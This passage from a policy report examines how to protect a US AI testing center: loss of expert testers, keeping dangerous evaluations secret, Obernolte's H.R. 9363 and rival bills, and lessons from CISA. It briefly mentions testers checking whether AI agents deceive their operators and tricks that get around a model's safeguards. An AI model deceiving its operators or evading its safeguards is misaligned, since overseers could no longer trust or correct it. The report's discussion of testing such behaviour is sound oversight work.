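AI testers rely on similar judgment. Suppose two teams use the same published test of whether a model can break into a computer network. An experienced tester on one team notices that the model keeps failing because of a badly configured tool, fixes the tool and sees the model succeed. A new tester on the other team, following the same protocol, records the failure and wrongly reports that the model is safe.

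Losing testers is therefore more dangerous than it looks, because the tests can continue without them and give falsely reassuring results. One way to catch the problem is for two teams to test the same model separately and compare their scores, as the British and American institutes have done. New staff can also work beside experienced ones before taking over, but this is harder when a government dismisses its recent hires or goes months without a permanent director.

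Staff who leave can still use their skills elsewhere. Tod Beardsley, who has sat on the CVE board since 2017, ran a vulnerability response section at CISA before moving to the security company runZero. Beardsley's account for runZero (2026) is one of the clearest public explanations of how the CVE program works. An AI tester who moves to METR or the British institute likewise remains available for outside testing.

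Staff who move to an AI developer keep their skills and may help make models safer, but they can no longer judge those models independently on the public's behalf. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Developers can pay far more than a government or a nonprofit, so they are likely to attract many of the people who leave.

### Trust between people, and trust in rules

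A company's security chief may call a particular official about a problem because that official has kept secrets before. When the official leaves, the security chief can still call the successor but doesn't have the same reason to trust them.

Regular meetings spread such trust among more people. At the airline industry's InfoShare meeting, safety staff describe their problems to competitors and the FAA in confidence. It started with a handful of operators, and by 2018 more than 800 people were taking part in the twice-yearly meeting. A network of that size can lose its FAA contacts after an election and still have hundreds of people who know each other.

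Firm rules help too, because then people don't have to rely on one official's character. The crew that landed on the taxiway could trust the reporting program without knowing the investigator. One major airline has given FAA inspectors free access to dozens of its live databases, knowing that they might find violations. It presumably expected the FAA to keep treating honest mistakes leniently whoever was in charge.

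AI developers have less basis for trust. Their agreements with the US center provide for confidentiality, but in 2026 officials moved part of the testing to other agencies and kept the framework for that testing secret. Developers that trusted the center's staff in April had to decide by August whether to trust people they might never have met.

### Tests that can't be published

Openness best protects technical work that is safe to share, but some of the most important AI tests are not. To find out whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, testers need detailed questions and correct answers, which together could serve as instructions. A test of hacking ability may include working attacks on software that people still use.

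Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish after a fix is ready, so secrecy can end within weeks or months. Testers can handle some AI problems the same way, such as a trick that gets around one model's safeguards. But a correct answer about making a pathogen will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today, because nobody can patch the underlying biology.

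Test results can also contain a company's secrets. A full report on an unreleased model might reveal how the developer built its safeguards, or what the model can do that a rival's can't. Most of these secrets lose their value as newer models appear, so a testing agreement could set a date for releasing the results. They would then become public even if the center no longer existed.

For the rest, testers can separate the method from the dangerous material. In an uplift study, for instance, they could publish how they recruited people, what each group was allowed to use, how long each group worked and how much better the group with AI did. Outsiders could then judge the study's quality without seeing the biological task, but they couldn't repeat the study and would have to trust that the task was realistic.

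The dangerous material needs to be stored in a second secure place. The Energy Department's laboratories already take part in the US center's testing taskforce and know how to store secrets, so they could keep complete copies of the most sensitive tests and train people to run them. That would protect the work if the Commerce Department closed the center. It would offer less protection if the president wanted all such testing to stop, because the laboratories also answer to the president. A copy in London would be safer in that case, but the American government would have to agree to send it, and in September 2026 it was reluctant to let the British test the models at all.

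## Would a statute protect such a body, and should it?

A president could order both the Commerce Department and the Energy Department's laboratories to stop testing AI. However, no president can repeal a statute alone, and in 2026 members of both parties proposed writing the US center into law. A statute would make the center much harder to close. It would do less to protect the center's funding, staff and independence, judging by what has happened to CISA, which Congress created in 2018.

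### What a law can and can't guarantee

Congress usually funds an agency in two steps. First it passes an authorization, often as part of the law that sets up the agency, which sets a ceiling on what Congress plans to spend. Then each year it passes an appropriation, which provides the money. If Congress authorized $20 million for a testing center and then appropriated $5 million, the center would have $5 million.

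No statute authorized the US center, but Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorizing law would therefore not guarantee the center more money.

A law works better for provisions that cost little. Congress can require a body to exist, list its duties, make officials report on it every year, and let it hire experts outside the normal civil service rules. A commerce secretary who ignored such requirements would be breaking the law.

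But no law can make a secretary choose a good director or make a company trust the center with an unreleased model. Congress could force the company to hand the model over, but then the arrangement would no longer be voluntary.

### The House bill

Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the committee voted, contains these terms:

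- Testing. The director would offer developers voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The center could not regulate anyone.
- Money. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032.
- Hiring. The secretary could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary.
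- Secrecy. The center could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.
- Influence. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy that involved several agencies, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.
- Reporting. The secretary would tell Congress each year about the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and about how American AI compares with that of foreign adversaries.
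- Expiry. The law would end after five years.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. Its chairman, Brian Babin, wanted a higher budget but preferred to settle the figure later. Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on experts.

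Twenty million dollars would double the center's budget if Congress appropriated it, but that would still be less than a quarter of what IFP estimates the center needs.

The cap on experts also has a drafting problem. The text applies the limit of 15 to everyone the secretary appoints under a subsection that also covers ordinary staff, though the drafters probably meant to limit only "critical technical experts", as Roll Call describes it. Read literally, the cap would seriously constrain the center, which had about 30 employees in early 2025.

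The bill doesn't mention the existing center. The secretary would presumably keep its staff and research contracts and give it a fourth name.

The bill would have prevented few of the center's setbacks in 2026:

| What happened in 2026 | Would the House bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days | No. The secretary would still choose the director, who would have no fixed term |
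| Other agencies took the lead in reviewing advanced models | No, but the director would have had a seat in the discussions |
| Officials paused the center's public reports on models | Probably not, because publication would be optional |
| The center got a third name | Yes. A president can't change a statutory name by order |
| White House officials gained influence over the center | Probably not |

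Reuters relayed a report that around April Commerce Secretary Lutnick himself invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. The House bill would still allow a secretary to share control in this way.

The annual report might have made the most difference, because even during the pause in public reports, Congress would have been entitled to an account of new AI abilities that could affect national security.

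### The other proposals

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed a weaker guarantee for the center in April. His *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would require NIST to set up the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2027 and nothing for later years. Congress could end the center by not funding it.

Lieu's bill is better on research, though. It includes safety among the center's purposes and would require NIST to run a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups. It would also give staff, consortium members and the public a confidential way to report violations of scientific integrity rules. That could help a tester whose superiors wanted to change a finding, but it might not help if they only delayed a report.

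In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would write the center into law and require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

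The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the center, called this a "generational mistake".

In July the sponsors put many of the rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

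Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed the most demanding system in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles under which NIST would set standards, and the government and outside groups would conduct "continuous" testing of the most advanced models. Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report serious incidents. Government experts might test whether models can help with weapons, for example, while outside testers check whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell's staff had not yet written a bill or decided on the penalties.

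| Proposal | Would companies have to take part? | Stage after the November 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, H.R. 9363 | No | Through committee, apparently no floor vote |
| Lieu's bill | No | Apparently no committee vote |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Large developers would have binding duties | Never more than a draft, but partly continued in the FRONTIER Act |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes | Principles without bill text |

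Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. None of the proposals in the table appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed dies when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What the elections changed

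Democrats will run both houses of the new Congress, so the question may no longer be whether to protect a voluntary center. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) forecasts that a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act will pass in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The center could survive under such a law, but as part of a regulatory system.

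That forecast depends on President Trump, who keeps his veto, as Revell points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026). Hashim expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With that many seats and no defections, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

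Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026) contrasts progressives who want to curb the development of superintelligence with moderates such as Scott Peters, who finds the debate "pretty populist".

Some Republicans are interested, however. In September Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were reportedly negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, Smalley reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

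A bill that only wrote the existing center into law would probably be easier to pass than any of the stricter plans. It had unanimous support in a Republican-led committee, and the Trump administration had already chosen to keep the center.

### What a statute did for CISA

CISA has the kind of legal footing the center's supporters want. Congress created it during Trump's first term, and the secretary of homeland security can't abolish it by reorganizing the department. It still exists, but the second Trump administration has made it much smaller.

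At a Senate hearing on November 19, 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, put the agency's losses at 1,000 people and $385 million, according to Gooding's *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (2026). These are a critic's figures, not an official count, but they are broadly consistent with earlier reporting that the agency lost about a third of its staff in the administration's first year.

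CISA had also gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the data company Palantir, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (2026). LoSapio gave only general answers about how to restore the agency, according to Geller's *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026).

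The job requires Senate confirmation, which is meant to ensure that the director has support beyond the White House but can also keep the post empty. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds on LoSapio, signaling that they would object to a quick vote, according to DiMolfetta's *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (2026). LoSapio had denied at the hearing that rioters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

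The vacancy made it harder for companies to plan. DiMolfetta's *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump's latest CISA nominee* (2026) reports that industry sources wondered whether LoSapio would keep Nick Andersen, the acting director.

The House bill avoids this problem by letting the secretary appoint the US center's director without a Senate vote. But the secretary could already do that in 2026, and the center ended the year with an acting director too.

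CISA's statute still had value despite the agency's losses. By June 2026 the agency was preparing to hire again, according to DiMolfetta's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (2026). It didn't need a new legal basis to do so. CIPAC, which belonged to the same department and had no statute, took almost 16 months to replace.

The comparison has limits. CISA is a large agency with operational duties, while CIPAC was a framework for meetings, so the government might have kept CISA even without a statute. Still, CISA's record fits the research, which linked statutes to a lower risk of closure but counted weakened agencies as survivors.

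### Should a new government be able to undo this work?

The main reason to protect a testing body is that a government can dismiss experts in a day but need years to replace them. In early 2025 the US center came close to losing most of its staff because they were recent hires. If a new government dismissed such experts and later changed its mind about AI risk, it would have to recruit again in competition with companies that pay far better.

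A skeptic could reply that expertise in AI ages quickly. A test that was hard for the best models in 2024 may be useless in 2026, even if a law protects the test or the people who wrote it. This is a fair argument against writing testing methods into a statute. It is a weaker argument against protecting staff, because experienced testers are more likely to notice that a test has become too easy.

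Supporters can also argue that companies will share more with an office they expect to last. The evidence for this is mixed. The oil and gas sector withheld findings from the government after CIPAC closed, but it was waiting for legal protection, which matters whether or not an office is permanent. None of the US center's five partners appears to have left during the turmoil of 2026. The secrecy clause in the House bill may therefore matter more to companies than the guarantee that the center will exist.

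The most basic objection to protecting such a body by statute is democratic. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, Trump won, and the new administration dropped some of the work the order had inspired. If a law had prevented that, voters would have had less control over AI policy.

But voters elect Congress too, and a law that both parties support has a better democratic claim than a secretary's private decision. Congress can also restore what a president drops. The House committee approved a second bill on the same day as Obernolte's, which would direct NIST to support research on the origin of digital content. That subject is close to the work on synthetic content that the center lost in 2025.

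A common compromise leaves policy to elected officials and protects only the technical work, so a new government could ignore a test result but would still have it. But choosing what to test is itself a political decision. The center's founding plan covered discrimination by algorithms, while its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated Chinese propaganda. Both can be measured, but each appeals more to one administration than to the other. A law can reasonably protect tests for hacking and weapons, which both administrations wanted, and leave more disputed subjects to each elected government.

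Another reason for caution is that the center's staff could become too sympathetic to the companies they work with. They depend on these companies for access, may hope to work for them later, and meet with them privately to discuss their products. A statute would protect the center even if its staff lost their independence. The House bill adds to the risk by letting a company veto the publication of information it supplied.

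But a body without a statute may depend on companies even more. The center survived in 2025 partly because its supporters, including large developers, organized to defend it. An office that needs its partners' lobbying to stay open has a reason not to offend them. A statute that guaranteed the office's existence would weaken that reason, though companies could still lobby over its budget.

The hardest objection to answer is that a weak voluntary body may delay binding rules. Companies can point to the center as proof that the government is already checking their models. If a developer told the center that its new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and then released the model anyway, the House bill would bar any agency from using the developer's information to restrict it. It is unclear whether the ban would also cover the center's own test results.

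Events in 2026 suggest that the delay isn't inevitable. Cantwell co-sponsored S. 3952, a Senate bill that would write the center into law and have it develop voluntary standards, and later that year she proposed compulsory testing. Any regulator would also need people who can test models, and Congress could give new powers to a working center faster than it could build one. The voluntary body is more likely to cause delay if the same law blocks other rules, so whether a bill overrides state laws matters more than whether it names the center.

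### Fixed terms, longer funding, publication and review

Congress could protect the center's work in more specific ways than guaranteeing its existence. A fixed term for the director, such as five years, would normally run past a presidential election and make an early dismissal look unusual. But it wouldn't force a director to stay, so it might not have prevented Chris Fall's resignation.

A fixed term doesn't prevent dismissal either. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, but in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a powerful regulator. Courts might uphold the protection for a director with no regulatory power. A more modest rule would require the secretary to explain any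 early dismissal to Congress in writing.

Multi-year funding would let the center offer experts longer contracts and plan tests that take more than a year. The six-year authorization in the House bill doesn't provide such funding, because Congress would still decide on the money every year. To provide it, Congress would have to appropriate, for example, $100 million at once and let the center spend it over five years.

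Even advance funding wouldn't be entirely safe. Congress used to fund public broadcasting two years ahead, largely to protect it from political pressure. In the Rescissions Act of 2025, Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved. Advance funding therefore protects a body better from delay and neglect than from a president and Congress who agree to cut its budget.

Requiring publication would address the center's 2026 problem more directly. Under the House bill, the director "may" publish evaluations. Congress could instead require the center to publish its methods and a summary of each evaluation within, say, six months of a model's release. The center could leave out trade secrets and dangerous details, but it would have to tell the congressional committees what it had withheld and why, so officials would have to give a reason for suppressing a report.

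In response, some developers might stop volunteering their models. Publishing only after release would reduce that risk, since competitors could test the model themselves by then. Cantwell's framework goes further by requiring developers to disclose risks themselves, so the public would learn something even if the center published nothing.

Both House bills provide for review by setting an end date, five years after enactment in Obernolte's and six in Lieu's. If Congress passed the same texts in March 2027, Obernolte's center would expire in March 2032, during a presidential campaign, and Lieu's in March 2033, two months into a presidential term. Either deadline could let a few opponents close the center by blocking renewal, as nearly happened to the 2015 sharing law. Congress could avoid this by ordering an independent review in the third year of each presidential term and letting the center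 continue unless lawmakers voted to end it.
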